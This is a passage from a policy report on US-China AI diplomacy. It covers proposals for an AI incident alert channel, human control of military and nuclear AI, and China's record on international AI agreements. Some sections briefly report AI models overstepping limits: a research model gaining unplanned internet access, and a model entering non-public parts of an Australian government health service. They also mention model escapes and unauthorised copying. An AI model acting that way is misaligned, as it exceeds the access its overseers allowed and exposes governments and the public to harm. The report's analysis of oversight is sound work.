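| The event threatens national security | Large AI-run cyberattacks, whoever made the model | Each government decides for itself what threatens security |
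| A serious incident involves the sender's own models | Accidents at the sender's laboratories | Unclear for models that anyone can download |
| The developer cannot show that a model is under control | Escapes and unauthorised copying | Leaves out deliberate misuse by people |
| The other government could mistake the event for an attack | Accidental intrusions into its networks | Leaves out slow or hidden harm, such as help with a biological weapon |

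The best starting point is to combine the last two, so that one country alerts the other when a model is out of control and could affect the other country, or when the model's actions there could look deliberate. This is narrower than Bessent's September test, but officials on both sides could apply it quickly without agreeing on what national security means. The dialogue could take up misuse separately, as the non-official talks suggest.

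The International Health Regulations offer a useful way to handle borderline cases. A government that suspects a dangerous outbreak answers four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A duty officer could answer similar questions about an incident involving an AI model before anyone understood its cause.

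Ruhl goes further, proposing that each side announce major training runs and new military systems that use AI. This would make surprises less likely, but it would also let each government track the other's progress, so neither is likely to accept it as a first step.

### Who has to tell the government

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, made American companies tell the federal government about their largest training runs. California's law on frontier models, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers send these reports to a state emergency office, which has no direct channel to the Chinese government.

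Washington could continue to rely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. This is quick to arrange and sometimes works, but a company may hesitate if an admission could bring lawsuits or help a competitor. Washington could also write a reporting duty into the agreements under which the Commerce Department tests companies' models. This would need no new law but would cover only the companies that sign. A statute would cover every company and could protect those that report in good faith, but it would take the longest, and the administration is wary of new rules for AI companies. Reporting agreements with the few developers of frontier models are therefore the realistic option for 2027.

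Chinese companies have stricter deadlines on paper. Rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory without disrupting a network. Chinese managers may also fear punishment more than American managers do, and short deadlines don't remove the temptation to classify an incident as minor.

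### Which office sends and receives

Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs an office that monitors technical emergencies, and a trade dispute could disrupt the channel as easily as it could disrupt the talks. In ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, a former American diplomat recalled that earlier talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues. Officials should therefore keep the channel separate from the trade teams, even if those teams set it up.

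The existing defence hotline would suit an incident with a drone or a warship. It would be a bad choice for a fault at a civilian laboratory, because a message from the Pentagon would make the event look military. A direct link between the people who test models at the Commerce Department and at a Chinese counterpart would get the message to someone who understood it. But testers do not normally work at night, and they have no authority to order military forces to wait.

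In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff. The body would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. The existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren model the body on the US-China talks on military safety at sea, which began in 1998, and argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. But China cancelled those talks too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The alert line should therefore work even when the body above it is not meeting.

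The State Department's risk reduction centre is the strongest candidate for the American end. Its staff work around the clock and already exchange formatted notices with other governments. Beijing would have to name an office with similar hours and the authority to alert officials in the Cyberspace Administration and the armed forces at any hour. The need for that authority is easy to overlook. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

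### What a message contains, and how fast it goes

The first message should be short enough for a duty officer to write without calling an engineer. It could state what happened and when, whether it is still going on, whether a person directed it, which networks or countries it may have reached, and what the sender is doing about it. It should also include any requests, such as blocking certain traffic or holding off on retaliation, and a time for the next message. The cause can be left for a later message, because early explanations are often wrong.

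Each side could write in its own language, as on the 1963 line, with standard terms agreed beforehand. The glossary work by Brookings and Tsinghua would save time. The two sides should also agree on severity labels, so that the receiver does not have to judge from the tone how worried the sender is.

How fast a message must travel depends on the danger. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to experts from both countries in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the experts' proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. In most civilian cases, a laboratory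 would need hours just to find out what its model had done.

A first notice could be due within an hour of a government learning of an AI incident, or immediately if the other side might be about to respond with force. A fuller account could follow within three days. The receiver's only immediate duty would be to confirm that a person had read the message. Chinese officials often need approval from above before they say anything of substance to a foreign government, and a bare confirmation would let them respond without waiting for it.

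### Checking a message and protecting secrets

The receiver has to know that a message is genuine. In November 2022, hours after a missile killed two people in Poland, a Russian prankster posing as the French president got through to President Andrzej Duda by phone. Voice-copying software has since made such tricks easier. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a workshop on nuclear crisis communications. Participants wanted cryptographic proof of identity at every stage and backup routes in case an attacker cut the main one. The AI channel also needs protection that AI cannot break. One-time keys, like those used on the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, have an advantage because their secrecy does not depend on a mathematical problem that a model might solve.

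A message that is proven to come from the other government can still be false, since a government that had attacked on purpose could report an accident. The sender can include details that the receiver can check, such as the network addresses involved or when the activity should stop. If Washington reported that a developer had shut a model down at noon and the intrusions continued until evening, Beijing would know that the account was wrong or incomplete. If the activity stopped when predicted, that would show that the sender had control over it, though the sender could still be lying.

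Much of the useful technical detail is sensitive because it could reveal how capable an unreleased model is or how to repeat an attack. A simple rule is to describe what the model did and leave out how it did it, unless the receiver needs the method to stop the damage. Kyle Chan's proposal to begin with limited exchanges would fit this rule. Officials should also check their own laws in advance. Technical information can fall under American export controls, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. If the final Chinese rules made no exception for emergencies, a Chinese engineer might need a licence to explain an accident.

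### Two tests of the design

The author uses the two cases below to test the design, asking whether each would call for an alert if the channel were already open. Neither is a reported use of the channel.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause began on the day Bessent proposed the alert system in New York and was still in force when the two governments announced their agreement.

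Under Bessent's September test an alert would probably not have been due, since limited access is some way from a national security event. The November wording is harder to apply. The company took the incident seriously enough to stop its most important work for eleven days, which suggests that it was "serious" in some sense. Under the narrower test proposed above, the answer depends on whether OpenAI could quickly show that the model was contained and had not reached systems in China. If it could, no urgent alert was due, though a routine notice would have been good practice for both offices. It might have read:

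> A research model at a US company gained limited internet access. The company has stopped training and testing its most capable models. We have found no contact with systems in China. We are not requesting any action. We will write again within three days.

American officials would have had reasons not to notify Beijing. Doing so would have revealed that a leading American company had halted its best models, and given some idea of what one of them could do. Xi was also due in Washington that week, and officials might not have wanted to begin a summit by admitting a failure. A message would also have done little to contain the model. OpenAI now has a system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, much faster than two governments could exchange messages. In a case like this, the channel would mainly help prevent a misunderstanding.

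An earlier OpenAI incident shows when that would matter. In June 2026 one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an alert would clearly have been due, because Beijing would have seen an American company's model intruding into a government health system and could easily have taken it for espionage.

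The second case is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

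Here the definitions give opposite answers. A new way to attack cryptography in use around the world could easily be a national security event, so under the September test an alert was probably due. But nothing had gone wrong with the models. They had done what researchers wanted, which makes "incident" an odd word for it, and no one had lost control of them. Under the narrower test no alert was due. A courtesy notice on the day before publication could have been brief:

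> Two US companies will announce tomorrow that their AI models have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US post-quantum standards are not affected. We will not share the methods.

Beijing would have learned little from such a notice that it could not read a day later. The value would have been political, since China would have heard the news from Washington rather than from the press. But the reasons for silence are much stronger than in the OpenAI case. An intelligence agency that knows of a weakness in a rival's encryption may be able to read the rival's messages until the rival fixes it. Even without details, the rival's mathematicians would learn from early notice that there is something to find. Washington had already briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according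 to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). No alert to Beijing has been reported.

China would probably have behaved in the same way. Its rules on software flaws, in force since 2021, give makers two days to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry. They also forbid people to pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a similar weakness would therefore be under rules that favour telling its own government over telling anyone abroad. If negotiators included such discoveries in the channel at the start, both governments would be making a promise that their intelligence agencies would press them to break. Negotiators should say openly that the channel does not cover discoveries, so that silence about one does not look like a broken promise.

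### Objections

False alarms are an obvious worry. Ruhl mentions that a public database already lists thousands of AI incidents, and a duty officer who received even a small share of them would soon stop reading carefully. A mistaken alert during a crisis could also cause the panic it was meant to prevent. A narrow threshold would limit the number of alerts, and severity labels and a standard message for withdrawing an alert would help with the remaining errors. Routine traffic between the nuclear centres shows that notices need not cause alarm when both sides are used to them. Some false alarms would still occur, but they are acceptable if the alternative is that one side works out alone why the other's software is inside its networks.

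The suspicion that each side would use the channel to gather intelligence is partly justified. Bessent has promoted it as a way to get more transparency, and any alert tells the receiver something about the sender's models. But the sender chooses what to write, and the more likely failure is that both sides would write too little for the messages to be useful. A published minimum of the kind described above would make that harder. Even R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which warns Washington against signing enforceable limits on AI, lists crisis management channels among the goals that would not constrain American development.

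The most serious objection is that China would not answer. American officials have complained for years that calls to China go unanswered in a crisis, and the refusal of February 2023 was deliberate. Some Chinese officials think American forces might take more risks near China's coast if they believed a phone call could limit the consequences. This argument is weaker for a laboratory accident, which no one causes on purpose, but it would apply to any incident involving an American military system.

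A well-designed channel can make silence from China's leaders less damaging, although better equipment would not change a decision to stay silent. Austin needed a minister to take his call, and the minister refused. A duty officer can receive a written notice, and China's leaders can read it while publicly refusing to talk. Daily test messages would also show within hours whether someone had stopped monitoring the line. The two governments could start those tests before agreeing on a definition of an incident.

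## Agreeing limits on military AI

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only specific limit on military AI that appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting. Two years later Bessent described a wider understanding between Trump and Xi, but China's accounts of their meeting do not mention military use.

### The Lima statement

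According to the White House readout of the Lima meeting, the presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), dated the next day, contains the same phrase. Both texts add that the two countries should be "prudent and responsible" in developing AI for military use.

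Xinhua's Chinese report, by Han and Yang, includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI in general. Its nuclear sentence could mean either that people should keep control of the decision or that the two countries should stick to an existing decision that people control the weapons, but the ministry's English version resolves this slight ambiguity.

Before a nuclear launch, satellites and radars pick up signals, software separates missiles from sunlight and debris, officers judge whether an attack is under way, and planners give the leader options. The leader chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. Read literally, the Lima statement covers only the leader's choice. It leaves each government free to use AI for early warning, picking targets and drawing up the options.

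Those earlier steps can largely determine the choice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He would have found that decision harder to defend if software had already analysed the evidence and rated an attack as nearly certain. The problem is becoming more pressing for China, because the Pentagon has reported for several years that Beijing is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands. Chinese leaders would then have minutes to act on the information from their sensors and software.

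The United States had already made a broader promise on its own in its 2022 nuclear review, which committed it to keeping a person involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers at least some warning and planning software ("informing") and the transmission of the order ("executing"). The Lima statement uses neither word. China may have refused to accept them, or the American negotiators may have preferred a short sentence they could get agreed before Biden left office.

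The short sentence on AI and nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, by Sullivan's account, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also reports that China resisted for months before Lima. The two countries had barely discussed nuclear weapons for years. Their arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for the first time in nearly five years, but they reached no specific result and announced no date for another meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. In July 2024 China suspended the arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing usually argues that its arsenal is much smaller than the American one and that Washington should cut first. Chinese officials may have seen a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons as the start of the arms control they were trying to avoid.

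Two months earlier, China had also declined to endorse the text of a summit on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" and left Beijing to explain the rest, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China may have been more willing to agree in Lima because Xi was settling one sentence with an American president as an equal, whereas in Seoul it would have been adding its name to a long document from a summit hosted mostly by American allies. This explanation is a guess, but it fits China's general preference for texts it helped to write.

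It is unclear how firmly the two governments still hold to the statement. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry it out. Neither the AI passages that the two governments published in September 2026 nor the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen repeat it. In late 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The US vote is weak evidence that Washington has changed its mind about who should decide on a nuclear strike, since the administration objects to most UN rule-making on AI. An American official could test Beijing's position by proposing to repeat the Lima sentence word for word in the next joint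 text. Neither government would lose anything by agreeing if both still hold to it, and a refusal would be informative.

### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

Bessent announced the newer understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met. He described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes. The table shows them beside Xi's sentence from his meeting with Trump, in Xinhua's English version.

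| Wording | What it would cover, taken literally |
|---|---|
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, down to firing one interceptor |
| Bessent: SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, but from beginning to end |
| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of a major operation, and nothing after it |
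| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, civilian or military, with no mention of decisions or weapons |

Taken strictly, the broadest of Bessent's three versions would forbid weapons that both navies already carry, while the narrowest would allow a fully autonomous campaign once a general had ordered it to begin. He was speaking on television and probably did not intend three separate rules, but negotiators would have to choose one and decide what counts as a "major" operation. A blockade of Taiwan would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether one drone sinking one patrol boat would, although that could start a war.

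Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, Xi calls for human control in a sentence about AI safety risks, after remarks on drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. Nothing in it refers to weapons or armed forces. After Lima, the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not answer Reuters at first (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*), but it published the matching sentence within a day. The two weeks of silence after Shenzhen are therefore a warning sign, though not a denial. Xi's words are broad enough for a Chinese official to claim later that they did or did not cover military AI.

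It is also odd that a treasury secretary announced a military understanding. Neither country's defence establishment has published instructions to carry it out. At present the understanding is an American official's account of a conversation, and military planners in either country would be unwise to rely on it.

### Two definitions of control

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum, so what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The policy is mainly a decision-making procedure, which the Pentagon runs alone.

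In a July 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by five features. Such a weapon is lethal, no person controls it at any point in its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It also kills regardless of the circumstances or the target, and it can learn by itself until its abilities exceed what people expected.

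Outside analysts generally think China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would cover only weapons that have all five features. Few generals would want such a weapon, since it would be nearly as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy. China would permit other autonomous weapons as "acceptable" if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Beijing can therefore say it supports a ban while giving up very little, about as much as the United States, which opposes one.

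Three cases show how much the two policies allow.

If a ship's radar first detects a missile flying just above the waves at 20 kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second arrives in a little over a minute. A faster one arrives in about 20 seconds. As a last line of defence, warships therefore carry guns that can detect, track and fire by themselves once the crew has switched them to automatic. These guns are acceptable under China's definition because the crew can switch them off. The American directive exempts most such defences from senior review, provided an operator supervises them. Only Bessent's broadest sentence would rule them out, unless turning the system on counts as being "involved".

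People don't always correct a machine's mistakes, even when they have the final say. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The drone swarm is a harder case because it does not clearly fit either category in China's paper. Suppose a commander sends 100 drones to destroy air-defence radars inside a marked area over half an hour, and the enemy jams their radio links. The drones continue and pick their own targets. They fail China's test for an acceptable weapon because nobody can stop them, but they also lack one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon because they attack only radars. Under the American directive, the Pentagon could approve the swarm after review, on the ground that the commander exercised judgment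 in choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target.

In the last case, software searches phone records and drone video to produce a list of targets, and an officer approves each in a few seconds. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each name from a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently. Neither policy clearly treats the software as an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the final decision.

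| Case | China's ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Pentagon directive | Bessent's narrowest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Allows it | Allows it, usually without senior review | Allows it |
| Jammed drone swarm | Does not catch it | Can allow it after senior review | Allows it if a commander ordered the attack |
| Target list approved in seconds | Does not catch it | Does not treat it as an autonomous weapon | Allows it |

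In all three cases, both governments could truthfully say that people were in control. The target list is probably the most worrying case, because it satisfies the wording of every rule even though the officer may do little more than press a button.

A useful agreement would have to state what the officer in charge must be able to do. For a target list, that could mean seeing evidence other than the software's own score and having time to check it. The officer would also need to be free to reject a target. Drones in a swarm could be required to return or disarm themselves if they lost contact. Armies will resist a fixed minimum time for checking, because the right time depends on the threat they face. They might accept keeping a record of how often officers reject the software's suggestions. A rejection rate as low as one in a thousand would mean either that the software is very accurate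 or that officers aren't really checking its suggestions.

### The UN talks of November 2026

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were discussing whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted talks on a legally binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such talks or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The same campaign says 130 countries worldwide support a binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

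*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his sequence of drafts is detailed. On Friday the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". After midnight the treaty's supporters accepted "an instrument" instead. In the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" the instrument and include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

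The UN talks produced a mandate for a group of experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

China was much less visible than Russia or the United States, and had no need to object while Russia was disputing individual verbs. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but not China. That omission doesn't mean China supports the treaty most states want. China abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that the United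 States then supported. A treaty based on China's five features would also forbid almost nothing.

Bessent's announcement can be reconciled with the American position. On the day he spoke, his government was resisting binding rules on much the same subject, but its delegates favoured voluntary norms, and the understanding he described is a voluntary norm. Over the next two years, the experts will probably ask both delegations what human control means. If the two governments had agreed on an answer between themselves, it would strongly influence the discussions. Without one, each can use the consensus rule to block the other's definition.

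### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The texts issued at these summits are not binding, and any government can endorse them without waiting for the others. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit and issued a revised version that November.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
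|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

China endorsed only the text from The Hague, the most general of the four, which asked states to use military AI responsibly but left them to work out how. It stopped endorsing the texts when they became more specific in Seoul, and the United States stopped after its government changed. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that Trump's 2025 security strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to adopt AI faster.

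The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration asked states to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November. Washington could not keep the wording even in a document it wrote for willing partners, so it is less surprising that the sentence it agreed with Beijing a year later was so short.

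BTW Media reported that the A Coruña text covered human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment. *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, an article reposted by Newswav, argues that the American and Chinese refusals made other governments hesitate too. It quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". All might be safer if all held back, but each fears being the only one to do so.

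Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. But he said countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons and that people must keep control over the use of force, according to the South China Morning Post. As the three cases show, countries can agree on that principle and still have most of their differences to settle.

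### Military crisis communications

By 6 December 2026 neither government had announced that the military memorandum on crisis communication, which they had agreed in September to speed up, was complete. Commanders will need it more as they use more autonomous systems, although it is not specifically about AI. An officer who finds a foreign drone where it should not be has to know whether anyone ordered it there. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the ship operating it was trying to recover it. The two governments took five days to arrange its return, even though the drone was unarmed and slow and everybody knew who had it.

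The two armed forces could build on existing procedures. In 2014 they signed memoranda on announcing major military activities and on conduct when ships meet, and in 2015 they added rules for meetings between aircraft and for using their telephone link in a crisis. But Beijing has repeatedly suspended or refused military talks. It suspended military contacts in January 2010 after Washington announced $6.4 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. Most of the military talks it cancelled after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan did not resume until after the Woodside summit, fifteen months later. In June 2023 China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions, refused to meet Austin in Singapore.

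American officials think they need these contacts most when relations are bad, but Chinese officials tend to treat them as something that good relations make possible. Cutting them off is therefore an easy and visible way for Beijing to protest, and one it is unlikely to give up for the sake of AI talks. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to keep doing "the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid serious setbacks in the relationship. Another large arms sale to Taiwan is the most likely cause of the next suspension.

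The memorandum, like the incident channel, would therefore be more useful if some of it continued during a political dispute, even if only written notices about drones or other uncrewed systems that have lost contact.

### Are unverifiable pledges worth having?

Neither the US nor China can verify that the other is following the Lima statement, and neither could verify compliance with the understanding Bessent described. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval before it fires, and an engineer could change that with a software update after they left. A government is even less likely to let a rival examine its nuclear command network than its drones.

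In Lima, Sullivan said he did not believe there was any imminent risk of someone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. A critic could reply that the two presidents had therefore promised not to do something neither intended to do. Sullivan defended the promise by saying "you need to start somewhere". He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers that were both strong in AI could not agree on anything in either field.

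There is historical evidence for each view. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. But in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and both governments largely did so, without a treaty or inspectors.

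Game theorists call a promise "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice and no one can enforce it. It can still help when both sides want the same result and each only needs to hear that the other wants it too. It helps much less when either side would gain by cheating. Keeping the nuclear decision in human hands is close to the first situation, because a leader who gives up that decision loses power over his own forces, whatever the enemy does. The drone swarm is closer to Brekelmans' dilemma, because a side that keeps its promise may lose the battle if its drones must wait for permission over a jammed radio and the enemy's drones don't have to.

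The Lima statement is worth having, even though it probably changed nothing when it was made. Officers in both countries can cite their presidents when someone proposes automating another step in the use of nuclear weapons. A promise about conventional weapons would need more than a statement to back it before anyone should rely on it.

At least some of these pledges have consequences for the governments that make them. The US and China both declined to endorse a non-binding text in A Coruña, and Russia spent a night in Geneva opposing the word "negotiate". Governments don't usually go to that trouble over words they expect to ignore. They seem to think that a specific promise will cause them problems later with allies, courts or their own military lawyers. A government's ready acceptance of a text is therefore a rough sign that the text commits it to little.

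Negotiators could look for promises that require a small sacrifice and that the other side can partly observe. Each government could publish the rules its officers follow when software proposes a target, or explain at a closed meeting how it tests a drone's behaviour after the radio link fails. On nuclear weapons, they could extend the Lima sentence to early warning by promising that a person will assess every warning of attack before it reaches a leader. Neither side could check the other's compliance with either promise, but both would have the same reason to keep the new one as the original.

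## What China has signed, proposed and declined

Since 2023 China has accepted nearly every broad text on civilian AI offered by other governments. None of these texts requires Beijing to change a law or let outsiders examine a Chinese company. China has also proposed its own set of principles, action plan and organisation. It remains outside several smaller groups, most of which are not known to have invited it. The American record is less consistent, because the Trump administration has turned against UN work on AI that Biden's diplomats helped to start.

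| Text or body | Date | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Proposed it | Has not endorsed it |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on testing new models | November 2023 | Had no part in the session | Supported it |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Drafted it |
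| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Drafted it | Co-sponsored it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Took no part | Signed |
| UN Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Accepted it | Accepted it |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 | Outside, with no known invitation | Founding member and first host |
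| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Signed | Declined |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Proposed it | Has not endorsed it |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | August 2025 | Supported both | Let them pass, then voted against the panel's members |
| Pax Silica, a group on chip and mineral supply | December 2025 | Outside; the group aims to reduce dependence on China | Founded it |
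| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| WAICO founding agreement | July 2026 | Signed; ratified in November | Has not joined |
| APEC leaders' statement on digital technology | November 2026 | Agreed, as host | Agreed |

### Texts China accepted

China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence in the table that its officials take the risks of frontier models seriously. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The declaration contains none of China's usual complaints about export controls. But China also gained something by signing. Although some British politicians had wanted to exclude it from the summit, its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, helped found a new series of meetings.

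The British hosts admitted China to only part of the event. On the second day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which supported testing new models before release. British ministers had said in advance that some sessions would be for like-minded countries, so China's absence from the testing statement does not show whether it would have signed.

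In 2024 the United States and China backed each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution in March, which calls for safe and trustworthy AI and for respect for human rights in its use. More than 140, including the United States, co-sponsored the Chinese resolution in July, which calls for helping developing countries with training, infrastructure and research. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. The Chinese resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats usually use this phrase to mean an environment without American chip controls, which the United States kept after co-sponsoring the resolution.

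This exchange is still the most successful US-China diplomacy on civilian AI outside their bilateral talks. It took place before and after the Geneva meeting in May, where the two governments agreed on almost nothing. At the UN, each government wanted its own text passed and could offer to support the other's in return.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatures are a poor guide to which countries care more about safety, because the statement deals mainly with open access, jobs and energy use, and contains much less on dangerous models than the Bletchley text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague on global governance and national security. China could sign because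 the text matched what it already said about sharing the benefits of AI.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States did endorse the summit declaration, as did China and more than 80 others. The declaration consisted mostly of voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but he evidently did not think the declaration amounted to that.

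The UN's new bodies on AI come closest to what China has asked for. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, neither of which can make rules. The General Assembly settled the terms of both without a vote in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

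When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states approved them, including China and many American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach. The panel has two Chinese members and two American ones, and Roytburg names Bengio, who helped start the IDAIS meetings of scientists, as a co-chair. China's support for the UN as a venue was already clear, so its vote reveals little about whether Beijing wants the panel to produce findings. Chinese laboratories giving the panel evidence about their own models would be a better sign.

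### Refusals and missing invitations

China's clearest refusal on civilian AI came in Seoul on 22 May 2024, eight days after the Geneva talks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a frontier model's risks would become severe, such as when it could help someone make a chemical weapon or evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign.

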